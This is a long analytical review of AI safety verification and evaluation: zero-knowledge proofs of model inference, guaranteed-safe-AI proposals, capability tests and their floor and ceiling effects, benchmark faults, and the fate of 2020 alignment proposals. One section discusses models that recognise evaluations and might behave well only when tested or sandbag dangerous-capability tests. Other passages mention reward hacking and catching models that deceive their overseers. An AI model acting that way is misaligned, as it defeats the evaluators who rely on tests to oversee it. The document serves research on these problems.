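| VeriLoRA (2026) | One fine-tuning step, 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122 to 249 seconds | One A100 GPU |
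| Attestable (2026) | Output of Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 53 tokens a second | One H100 GPU |

The result in the last row would be a major advance if confirmed. Its speed per token is about 20 times that of zkLLM, with a model more than twice the size. But the figure comes from a company blog post that has not been peer-reviewed.

Xia and colleagues also measured several systems themselves. With zkLLM, proving one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model took 47.8 seconds for 2,048 tokens, an overhead of 249 times the ordinary computation. All 32 layers would take about 25 minutes. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports only 388 seconds for a model of that size, so proving time depends heavily on the set-up. In both cases, checking the proof took seconds at most.

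These figures are for a single pass through the model, but a model makes a new pass for every token it writes. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate that using zkLLM separately for each token of a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days. Newer systems such as DeepProve avoid this by proving the whole answer at once. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately so that many machines can work in parallel, which shortens the wait but doesn't remove the computation.

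Existing accelerators are poorly suited to proving neural network computations. Xia's team reviewed 20 hardware designs for speeding up zero-knowledge proofs. Nine focused on operations that matter most for other kinds of proof system, and only three had been tested on a neural network, in each case an older type of image-recognition network. A proof can also be impossible without enough memory. Proving one fine-tuning step of a 13-billion-parameter model was too large a task for a 40-gigabyte GPU but took 327 seconds on an 80-gigabyte one.

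Chip designers and the teams that write proof software would have to provide the remaining speedup. AI developers could also help by running their models in whole-number arithmetic from the start, so that the same calculation can be used for both the answer and the proof.

Even a proof that took little compute would leave some questions open. Xia and colleagues describe an attack in which a provider chooses weights that make a large model behave like a much smaller one. The proof is still valid, because the provider did run the model it committed to. They also found that the public zkLLM code they ran would accept altered weights, because that version did not tie the weights to the claim. The mathematics had been sound for decades, but the guarantee also depends on the software and on stating precisely what the buyer or regulator wants to know.

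### Proving less to prove it sooner

Proving every step of training takes far more computation than proving an output. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, mention an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes for each training step of a modest image network. They instead prove a property of the finished model. The developer commits to the weights before an auditor chooses the test questions, so the developer can't tune the model to the test. The developer then proves the model's score without revealing the weights. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion, with 512 tokens of text. A regulator could use this method to confirm a reported evaluation, but not to check that a developer kept to a limit on computing power or left out forbidden data.

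Peigné-Lefebvre's team proposes proving facts about training itself, but only for a random sample of steps. During the run, the developer would publish hashes of intermediate results while network taps recorded the traffic between machines. An auditor would later pick the steps to check, and the developer would repeat them and prove that the results match both records. The team estimates that this would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training. An earlier estimate for proving everything was about 500,000 times the cost of training.

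That comparison is too favourable, because the 2 to 10 percent doesn't include generating the proofs. The plan also doesn't yet cover training across several data centres, reinforcement learning, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token. The paper describes the last two as increasingly important for frontier models. It lists 13 open problems and gives an estimate of about 36 months for a deployable proof of concept, compared with six to ten years for custom chips. Xia and colleagues cite the same paper under the more cautious title *Proposals and challenges for zero-knowledge verification of frontier AI training*.

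### Guaranteed safe AI

None of these methods shows that a model will behave well. David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a way to do that in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A system counts as guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts. For an AI system that controls an insulin pump, they might be:

- A world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. Here it would cover how insulin, food and exercise change blood sugar.
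- A safety specification, which states what must hold. For example, blood sugar must not fall below a certain level.
- A verifier, which establishes that the system meets the specification in every situation the world model allows, or does so with high enough probability.

One possible guarantee is that the probability of violating the specification is at most ε according to the world model. What the patient cares about is the probability in reality. If the world model is wrong about the probability of any event by at most δ, then

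$$P_{\text{real}}(\text{violation}) \le \varepsilon + \delta$$

Suppose a proof gives ε as one in a million, but δ is 1 percent. The real risk could still be just over 1 percent, and a better proof would hardly change that.

AI has made the proof much easier to obtain. Proof assistants such as Lean check every step of a proof by machine, so it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI system wrote it. Writing such proofs used to be slow. Around 2009, a team proved the correctness of seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of code, after roughly 20 person-years of work. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof wrote Lean proofs for three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2025 a system from the company Harmonic wrote them for five. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) found that language models could write programs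 with machine-checked proofs for 82 percent of its specifications in the language Dafny, but for only 27 percent of those in Lean.

In all of these cases, the statement to prove came from outside the proof search. People translated the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand for AlphaProof, and the programming benchmark came with specifications. AI has therefore made the verifier's part easier, but these cases don't show that it can decide what "safe" should mean.

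World models have advanced in settings where people can write down the rules. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) represents an environment as a program and checks that the program reproduces the declared rules exactly. An agent can then plan in the program without accumulating errors. Errors can still come from the specification and from perception, which has to turn a messy scene into the program's symbols. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for models that learn from experience and still allow formal analysis. It cites work on learned models with a measurable error, but is mostly a research agenda. Neither paper comes close to a verified model of a hospital or an economy.

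### What became of Safeguarded AI

*Safeguarded AI*, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), set out to develop all three parts. ARIA originally planned a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to reduce the risks from other AI agents. The first of the programme's three technical areas covered a shared language and software for writing models and specifications and checking proofs. The second would use frontier AI to help experts build world models and to train verifiable systems. The third would apply the results in industry.

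In late 2025 ARIA moved away from its original plan for the second area and expanded the first. It says it was responding to the rapid advance of frontier AI, and it now aims for a broader set of mathematical tools. It has since turned the third area mainly towards cybersecurity. Dalrymple, who had led the programme, became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann is now programme director.

The change fits the pattern in the research. Proof tools have become more useful because AI can write more of the proofs. They suit software well because a programming language already defines what each instruction does, which provides much of the world model. ARIA has not said that the original plan was unworkable, so the change is only weak evidence against it. But ARIA moved away from the area that would have tackled world models most directly.

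Critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that anyone can model the world well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model needs only the detail that the specification requires, and that where effects are uncertain, it can allow for more possibilities than are realistic. This is a good answer for an insulin pump or software, but it is much less convincing for a general assistant that talks to millions of people, because a model that allows for everything people might do would rule out almost any action.

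Frontier models are also so large that nobody knows how to verify them in full. The gatekeeper was meant to avoid this problem by checking what an AI system proposes, such as a plan or a program, without proving anything about the network that produced it. This makes the proof manageable, but the gatekeeper still needs a world model that covers the proposal's consequences.

Faster computers won't supply the two missing parts, which are world models and a definition of acceptable harm. Experts in each field would have to build and test the models, and regulators or other public bodies would have to settle the definition. AI systems can draft both, but someone has to check the drafts against the real world, which no proof assistant can do.

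## Can tests be written for abilities that no model yet has?

Nobody can yet prove that a general-purpose AI system is safe, so developers and governments rely on evaluations. They want a test for a dangerous ability to be ready before any model has it. Writing difficult tasks in advance is fairly easy, but it is hard to know how well a test works while every model fails it.

When every model scores zero on a test, which is called a floor effect, the ability could be one small improvement away or ten years away. The test could also be broken, since a model will fail a task with a wrong answer key just as surely as one that is too hard. Repeating the test a few times doesn't settle much, because a model that succeeds 26 percent of the time still has about a 5 percent chance of failing ten times in a row.

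The opposite problem, a ceiling effect, occurs when models pass almost every task, so the test can't measure how much better the newest model is. Rapid progress leaves little time between a test being too hard and being too easy. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the pass rate of frontier models on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months.

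AI models passed few of the early tests of autonomous action. In 2023 the nonprofit METR, then called ARC Evals, published 12 tasks for AI agents, which are language models with tools that let them act on a computer. Four agents built on GPT-4 and Claude completed only the easiest tasks, though they made some progress on harder ones. Megan Kinniment and her co-authors warned that the tests gave little assurance about the next generation of models unless developers also ran tests partway through training.

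### Giving credit for part of a task

A test becomes informative sooner if it gives credit for partial progress. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which a model has to take over completely. AISI divided the task into 32 steps and estimated that it would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. The next model, Claude Mythos Preview, averaged 22 and completed all 32 in 3 of its 10 attempts.

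No model before Mythos Preview had finished the task. With pass-or-fail scoring, Opus 4.6 would have received the same zero as a model that could not complete the first step, and Mythos Preview's success would have come with much less warning.

But a model that averages 16 steps is not necessarily halfway to success. If all the steps were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt, such a model would pass each step about 95.3 percent of the time and finish the whole task in about one attempt in five. Opus 4.6 finished none of its ten attempts. By the same calculation, Mythos Preview should have finished 46 percent of its attempts, but it finished 30 percent. Ten attempts per model are too few to rule out chance, but we would expect these shortfalls if some of the later steps are harder.

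A difficult early step can also hide whether a model could complete later ones. AISI's second network, Cooling Tower, is designed to test attacks on industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed the test, but it got stuck in the sections with ordinary office computers, so AISI could not conclude that the model was bad at the industrial attacks.

Partial progress can also help to estimate success rates that are too small to observe directly. In 2024 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind divided tasks into milestones. They started the model from each milestone in turn, with the earlier work already done, and recorded how often it reached the next one. Multiplying the rates gives an estimate for the whole task:

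$$P(\text{success}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n$$

Here *pₖ* is the chance of reaching milestone *k* from the one before it. With five milestones and a 30 percent chance at each, the estimated chance of completing all five is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24 percent. A tester would need around 400 full attempts to expect one success, but 20 attempts per milestone, 100 in all, would give a rough estimate.

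Axel Højmark and colleagues tested the method later that year and found that it underestimated the true success rate on many tasks. This is a serious fault in a safety test because it makes a dangerous ability look more distant than it is. The method assumes a fixed route through the milestones, but a model may succeed by a different one. The floor effect also returns if a model never gets past one milestone, since a single zero makes the whole product zero.

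### Measuring difficulty in human time

A score of 16 steps on one network cannot be compared with a score on another test. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* describes the problem this causes for forecasters, who can't predict future models' benchmark scores because nobody has yet built benchmarks hard enough for those models. METR responded by ordering tasks by how long they take a skilled person. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that this time strongly predicts whether a model will succeed.

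*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the resulting measure, the 50% time horizon. It is the length of task, in human time, that a model is expected to complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure:

1. METR pays skilled people to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as a two-hour task. Where reliable times are missing, METR uses estimates or times from its own quality checks.
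2. The model attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
4. The horizon is the time at which this curve crosses 50 percent.

The curve is a logistic function, which one can write as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *h* is two hours and β is 0.6. The predicted success rate is 65 percent on one-hour tasks, 50 percent on two-hour tasks and 35 percent on four-hour tasks. The same curve reaches 80 percent at about 24 minutes, so the model's 80% horizon is only a fifth of its 50% horizon.

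The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model works on them. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50 percent success rate is an average across tasks. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

METR avoided the floor by including very easy tasks. The original ones took people anywhere from one second to 16 hours, as METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) explains, so even weak models got a score above zero. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these rounded horizons:

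| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

### Where the scale ran out

The estimate for Opus 4.6 has a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. To find where the curve crosses 50 percent, METR needs both tasks the model can do and tasks it can't. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so there was little evidence to set an upper limit. If a model passes almost everything, a curve that crosses at 20 hours may fit the results nearly as well as one that crosses at 60.

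METR enlarged its task suite only in January 2026. On 8 May, it added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

AISI reached the same limit with a separate set of shorter cybersecurity tasks. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* includes only six tasks that take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 always completed five, and always completed the sixth once AISI removed its cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. Without that cap, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

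AISI keeps the limit so that it can compare models over time, and it acknowledges that the capped results understate what the models can do. This is reasonable for measuring a trend, but a government that wants to know what an attacker could do with a large budget needs the uncapped result, which is now too high for the scale to measure.

The Last Ones is also nearing the end of its usefulness as a test. A later version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Neither network has active defenders. AISI expects that undefended networks will soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models, and it is adding defenders to its new networks.

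METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to an MIT Technology Review report relayed in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for a time horizon of about one working week for models such as GPT-6 Astra, doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, but they would put the best models well beyond the old 16-hour limit.

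Longer tasks solve the ceiling problem only for work that resembles the tasks. METR's original tasks are self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check, and models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons on real work. In the new results, models were also weaker on tasks that require judgement and worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The time horizon is therefore better evidence of how fast models are improving on tidy technical tasks than of what they could do in a job.

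### Faults that appear when models nearly pass

Faulty questions matter little while models fail most of a test, but they can cause most of the remaining failures once models improve. Suppose a test has 100 problems and 16 are impossible to solve. If a model solves 10 problems, the impossible ones account for 16 of its 90 failures. If a later model solves 80, they account for 16 of its 20 failures.

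Something similar happened with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems taken from real repairs to open-source software. A model solves a problem if its repair passes tests it can't see. The set is called "Verified" because in 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems from an older set and kept the ones that seemed sound.

By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the cause lay in the models or the problems. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit. The team ran its o3 model 64 times and selected the 138 problems that it did not solve consistently. At least six engineers then reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported.

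At least 59.4 percent of the 138 problems had serious faults. The most common fault was a test that required a detail the problem never mentioned. In one case, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct repair failed if it used any other name. Other tests checked for fixes to separate bugs that the description didn't mention.

There are 82 faulty problems, or 16.4 percent of the full set. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would have scored 83.6 percent, less than three points above the best score at the time. OpenAI has an interest in blaming the benchmark for its models' failures, but it published examples that outsiders can check. The audit probably missed some faults because it looked only at problems that o3 often failed, which made it much better suited to finding tests that reject good answers than tests that accept bad ones.

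Some models' training data had also included the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. On one of them, the model's written reasoning mentioned a setting that the hidden tests required, which it appeared to have learned from the software's release notes. Each of the three models that OpenAI probed, including one from Anthropic and one from Google, could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of some problems. Publishing a test early therefore gives its answers more time to end up in training data.

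OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter flagged 286 of its 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents and a researcher confirmed faults in 200, while panels of five engineers found faults in 249. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken. The top score of 80.3 percent is higher than the share of sound tasks, so the best model must have passed some broken ones. This is possible because some of the broken tests accept incomplete solutions.

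Expert-written questions can have just as many faults. Mathematicians wrote and reviewed the problems in FrontierMath, a collection run by the research organisation Epoch AI and funded by OpenAI. Epoch AI initially reported that a second review of a random sample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. People then checked the problems, and the update of 12 June addressed errors in 42 percent of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones. Of the 50 problems in Tier 4, the hardest group, 7 were removed and 12 were corrected.

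A strong model can therefore expose faults in a test in two ways. Its failures narrow the problems worth checking to a manageable number, as with SWE-bench Verified, and it can check the problems itself. OpenAI considers test faults easier to find than they were a short time ago because models can now inspect prompts, tests and attempted solutions in detail. A model may be able to check problems well without being able to solve all of them. But researchers writing a test for an ability well beyond present models can expect less of this help, and FrontierMath's first reviews suggest that expert care is not enough to replace it.

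### Models that recognise a test

A test can become less valid when the model recognises it. A weak model can't tell a test from real use, so it behaves much the same in both. A more capable model might behave well only when it suspects it is being tested, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues tested how well models can tell evaluations from real use. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts of both kinds from 61 datasets and asked models how likely each was to be an evaluation. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, meaning that it would rate a random evaluation as more test-like than a random real conversation 83 percent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. People scored 0.92. Both Gemini and people found it easier to recognise tests in which a model acts as an agent,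 the kind that METR and AISI use.

Gemini 2.5 Pro is an old model, so current models may well be better at recognizing tests. A model that recognizes a test may not behave differently, and the study did not measure whether models did. Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is better evidence on whether they do. Testers can also look for suspicion of a test in a model's reasoning, if the model writes it down.

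Researchers can make a test more realistic in advance, but they can't confirm that it is realistic enough. A 2026 model may be able to distinguish a simulated office from a real one even if no 2023 model could, so testers have to check again with each new model.

### What can be ready early

Testers can write tasks, divide them into steps and time people on them before any model can complete one. Timing people also helps protect against floor effects caused by broken tasks. METR generally gives people the same instructions and tools as the models, so a task that several skilled people finish is at least possible. The main obstacle is labour. Timing three people on a 40-hour task takes 120 hours of skilled work, and even AISI has only a few human timings for its six longest tasks. Researchers can practise testing for hidden tendencies on models with planted faults.

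Other parts of a test need a capable model. People can show that a task is possible, but they may not foresee every form of reward hacking. METR's reviewers look for it in every set of results and rescore the affected attempts. The right computing budget is also hard to set in advance. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so a limit that seemed generous for an earlier model could make a later one look weaker than it is.

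AI systems can help check tests, but there is little sign yet that they can design good ones. For METR's November update, models proposed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the proposals. According to Newsroom America, the researchers found none of them useful. This result is another floor effect, because it does not show how close models are to designing a test that researchers would want to use.

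## Which early methods have not become usable, and why?

The earlier sections mostly cover well-known methods, and methods tend to become well known because they worked or came close. A list made before anyone knew which methods would work is a fairer sample. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compares what Hubinger considered some of the leading candidates. It is dated 29 May 2020, one day after OpenAI released its GPT-3 paper, so he chose the proposals with little knowledge of what large language models would later make easy.

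The sample is still biased. Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, covered only proposals for building advanced AI with machine learning, and he described his own version of each. These proposals were also favourites at the time, so they have probably done better than a random selection of ideas from 2020 would have.

### What became of the 2020 proposals

Nobody appears to have built any of the 11 proposals as a whole. Each combines a way of training a model to do what people want with a way of catching a model that deceives its overseers. To catch deception, six use transparency tools, which are methods for reading what a model is computing, such as sparse autoencoders. The other five use relaxed adversarial training, which penalises a model throughout training according to how likely its overseer thinks the model is to do something catastrophic.

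The table splits the proposals into 14 components. The classification is our own interpretation, and a different split would change the counts. "Abandoned" means nobody appears to be trying to build the component as Hubinger described it.

| Component | State in 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on human feedback | In use | It is the core of RLHF |
| Human feedback with help from a model | Used in changed form | Developers use one layer of AI critics or raters |
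| Transparency tools to check a trained model | Used in changed form | Some audits include them among other tests |
| Repeated oversight during training | Used in changed form | Developers test intermediate versions, with a less capable overseer than Hubinger had in mind |
| Imitation as a limit on reinforcement learning | Used in changed form | RLHF penalises drift from the pretrained model |
| Debate with cross-examination | Still experimental | Training studies use short debates on tasks with known answers |
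| Relaxed adversarial training | Still experimental | No overseer can estimate the risk of catastrophe reliably |
| Verified myopia: confirming that a model ignores the later consequences of its answers | Still experimental | Researchers can train for it in small settings but can't confirm it |
| Training agents to cooperate in a shared environment | Still experimental | Agents that cooperate with each other may not cooperate with people |
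| Halting in situations unlike the training data | Still experimental | The boundary is unclear for a model trained on nearly every kind of text |
| Microscope AI: studying what a model has learned instead of letting it act | Still experimental | It has worked in narrow domains such as chess |
| Training one model to make another predictable | Still experimental | Models can describe parts of other models, with uneven accuracy |
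| Imitative amplification | Abandoned | No large-scale run is publicly known |
| STEM AI: a model confined to science and mathematics, with no knowledge of people | Abandoned | The leading systems for science are general models trained on human writing |

Only one component is in use roughly as described, and researchers were already running it in 2017. Four more survive in a changed form. Half of the components on the list are still experimental after six years, including most of those that depend on knowing what goes on inside a model.

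Iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling, both on Hubinger's list, have the best-documented histories. Impact penalties and chain-of-thought monitoring are not on the list, but they illustrate some difficulties more clearly than the listed proposals do.

### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, wanted to train models on questions too hard for a person to answer or judge. Their solution was to let the person split each question into easier ones and hand those to copies of the model. Training works as follows:

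1. A person, H, receives a question and asks copies of the model, X, a series of subquestions. At first X answers at random, so H does all the useful work.
2. H combines the subanswers into an answer. A second model, H′, learns to imitate how H chooses subquestions and combines the results, which saves human labour.
3. H′ and copies of X answer many more questions together. X trains on these answers and learns to produce each one in a single step.
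4. X now gives better subanswers, so H and X can answer slightly harder questions together. All of these steps run in parallel and continue until training ends.

If Amplify(X) stands for the person working with copies of X, each round aims for

$$X_{\text{new}} \approx \mathrm{Amplify}^{H}(X_{\text{old}})$$

Nobody supplies a correct answer, so the standard for a good one is implicit in how the person splits questions and weighs the results. After unlimited training, the model would behave like a tree of people consulting each other, which Christiano calls HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". If everyone in the tree asks ten subquestions and the tree has five levels below the top, it contains 111,111 people. Training doesn't require hiring all these people, because each round adds only one level. According to Hubinger, the hope for safety is that all the thinking in such a tree comes from people,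 whom the designers can choose and instruct.

The 2018 experiments used five algorithmic tasks. In one, the model was given a rule for shuffling 64 items and had to find an item's position after many shuffles. To find the position after 20 shuffles, H asks where the item is after 10, then asks where an item in that position goes after 10 more. A model that can answer questions about 10 shuffles can therefore help to answer questions about 20.

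The model learned all five tasks almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, depending on the task, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. A short program, rather than a person, played H, and Christiano and colleagues said the results give no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks.

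The experiments also showed how errors spread upwards. At each level, the person and model together were slightly less accurate than the model alone was one level down, because an answer is right only if several subanswers are. If each answer needs two correct answers from the level below, an answer five levels up depends on 32 of the simplest ones. If each of those is right 99 percent of the time, all 32 are right about 72 percent of the time (0.99³²).

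### People answering small parts of a question

Researchers did not need a capable model to study whether people can split up real questions. The nonprofit Ought studied this under the name factored cognition. Ought (2018) describes the aim as breaking difficult thinking into small pieces that individuals can supervise without knowing the big picture. Ought built two apps for experiments with people, Mosaic for questions that lead to further questions and Relay for passing work from one person to the next.

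Some problems split easily into parts. In *Solving math problems by relay*, someone involved in a relay experiment recalls a problem about prime numbers that needed a fast test for whether a number is prime. A person could write that test in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. Other problems have no obvious intermediate step, and finding one may take as much insight as solving the problem.

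By 2019 Ought had switched from having participants produce answers in pieces to having them judge, in pieces, the work of somebody who knew more than they did. More than 60 people worked on these experiments, for over 150 hours a week in total. Ought (2020) reports a trial in which participants judged claims about film reviews. Each person saw one step of an argument for a claim, but neither the review nor the other steps. People who saw only the claim did no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones. Evaluations of arguments with one or two levels of supporting steps did better across a range of settings.

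The trial gives only weak support to the idea that small judgements can add up to a useful one, because participants often disagreed about whether a step was valid, and Ought considered the method brittle even for arguments of one to five steps. An HCH tree would need thousands of such judgements. A poor result would also have been weak evidence against the theory, since its supporters never expected a few dozen people with small trees to solve very hard problems. Ought later concentrated on Elicit, an AI research assistant that became a separate company in 2023.

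### Summarising whole books

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes an OpenAI project that is probably the closest anyone has come to running amplification on a realistic task. GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens at once, and the novels in the training set averaged over 100,000 words, so the team's program cut each book into passages. The model summarised every passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one was left. People wrote and compared summaries at each level, and the model learned from both.

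This made supervision much less expensive, because a labeller could judge a summary of ten short summaries in minutes. Collecting the same data from people who had read the whole book would have cost over 50 times as much per example. To test the result, the team had two people read each of the 40 most popular books of 2020 and rate summaries from 1 to 7. Slightly more than 5 percent of the best model's summaries received a 6 and over 15 percent received a 5. Human-written summaries sometimes received these scores too, but their average was much higher than the model's.

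Splitting the task caused some of the weaknesses. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for a character's hand, and the model's summary described a marriage proposal. The model's input did not include the rest of the chapter, which makes clear that the request was for a dance. A theme can also disappear if it builds up through details that are each too minor to enter a chapter summary.

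The labellers could miss the same mistakes, because they judged each summary against the text that the model had received. Above the lowest level, that text consisted of other summaries, so a labeller near the top could approve a summary that faithfully repeated a mistake. Whole-book summaries were rated lower than the summaries from any separate step, and training on the upper levels was difficult. The last model, trained on the full tree, was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues suspected that accumulated errors contributed, as did the need for each new model to work from summaries unlike those in its training data.

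The project also left out two parts of the 2018 scheme. A fixed program split the books, so the model never learned to decide what to ask. Nor did the researchers train a single model to summarize a book in one step. That would have needed a much larger context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) and saved little computation, since most of the work was at the lowest level.

Since then, context windows have grown large enough to hold a whole novel. This removed the practical reason for splitting books, but not the original one, which is that people can't check a summary of a book they haven't read. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, also split problems into parts on their own. Their developers typically reward them for the final answer and don't require a person to endorse each step. Developers can thus get much of the capability expected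 from amplification without the human checks that were meant to make it safe.

I expect demand for amplification to return if developers run out of tasks with checkable answers, but it would still be unclear which tasks can be split. Wu and colleagues called this an open problem in 2021, three years after researchers set it aside in experiments with a hand-written program.

### Recursive reward modelling

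*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), by Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind, proposed recursive reward modelling, in which people judge a model's answers instead of showing it how to produce them. Developers first use RLHF to train a model on a task that people can judge unaided. That model then helps people judge a harder task, and their feedback trains the next model, which helps them judge a harder task still.

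One example was a model that writes fantasy novels. Reading a draft takes so long that a person could compare very few of them. Other models could help by summarising the plot, checking the grammar and describing how the characters develop. Each of these tasks should be easier than writing a novel, so people can train those models first.

Hubinger thought this approach might produce more capable systems than imitative amplification, because a model could have ideas that no person would think of and plan over longer periods. He also considered it harder to predict, because its tree mixes people with models optimizing for high ratings, while imitative amplification ends in a tree of only people. Models that had goals for the final answer could even compete to control it.

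Researchers have tested the helpers more than any other part of the plan. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries. Labellers who saw the critiques found about 50 percent more flaws. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, and their own summaries were harder to fault. But the team also found signs that a model can detect a flaw and fail to put it into words, which matters because a judge can only use the flaws that a critic reports.

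Two years later, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to find bugs in code. For part of its training, contractors inserted bugs into ChatGPT's answers and described them as a reviewer would. Nat McAleese and colleagues report in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) that reviewers preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63 percent of cases involving naturally occurring bugs. The critic also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated as flawless. It sometimes reported bugs that did not exist, but people working with it did so less often than the critic alone.

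These are good results for a first layer of help, but they give little support for adding a second. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) point out in *Human-AI Complementarity* that CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but a person working with CriticGPT did not outperform CriticGPT alone. If an AI critic does as well alone as with a person, a developer who wants accurate ratings has little reason to keep paying for the person.

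Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, looked for cases where people still improve accuracy. They asked people and an AI rater with a search engine whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini was accurate. The AI rater was right 87.7 percent of the time and a majority vote of people 80.6 percent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI rater was least confident, people were right 71.3 percent of the time and the AI rater 60.5 percent. Giving only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

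Accuracy rose to 91.3 percent when people could also see evidence that the AI had found. Showing them the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence made them rely on the AI too much. As people gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the more leading kinds of assistance made them less accurate. The participants were not professional fact-checkers, so experts might add more. But the arrangement works only while people are better than the AI at some identifiable part of the task, and the recursive plan is meant for tasks where that part may be very small.

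Recursive reward modelling survives today mostly as AI feedback, as in constitutional AI and the recent studies that trained models with debate. In these methods, a model still helps to judge another model, but there is only one layer of help, and often no person does the judging. In the 2018 plan, people gave the feedback at every stage, so that their standards would carry over to tasks they could not judge alone.

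### Impact penalties

An impact penalty discourages an AI agent from changing its surroundings more than its task requires. It is meant for cases where the designers' reward leaves out something they care about. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded only for speed might knock over a vase because going around it takes longer.

Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020), measures impact by how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. The agent chooses actions to maximise

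$$R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \lvert Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,a_0)\rvert}{\sum_i Q_i(s,a_0)}$$

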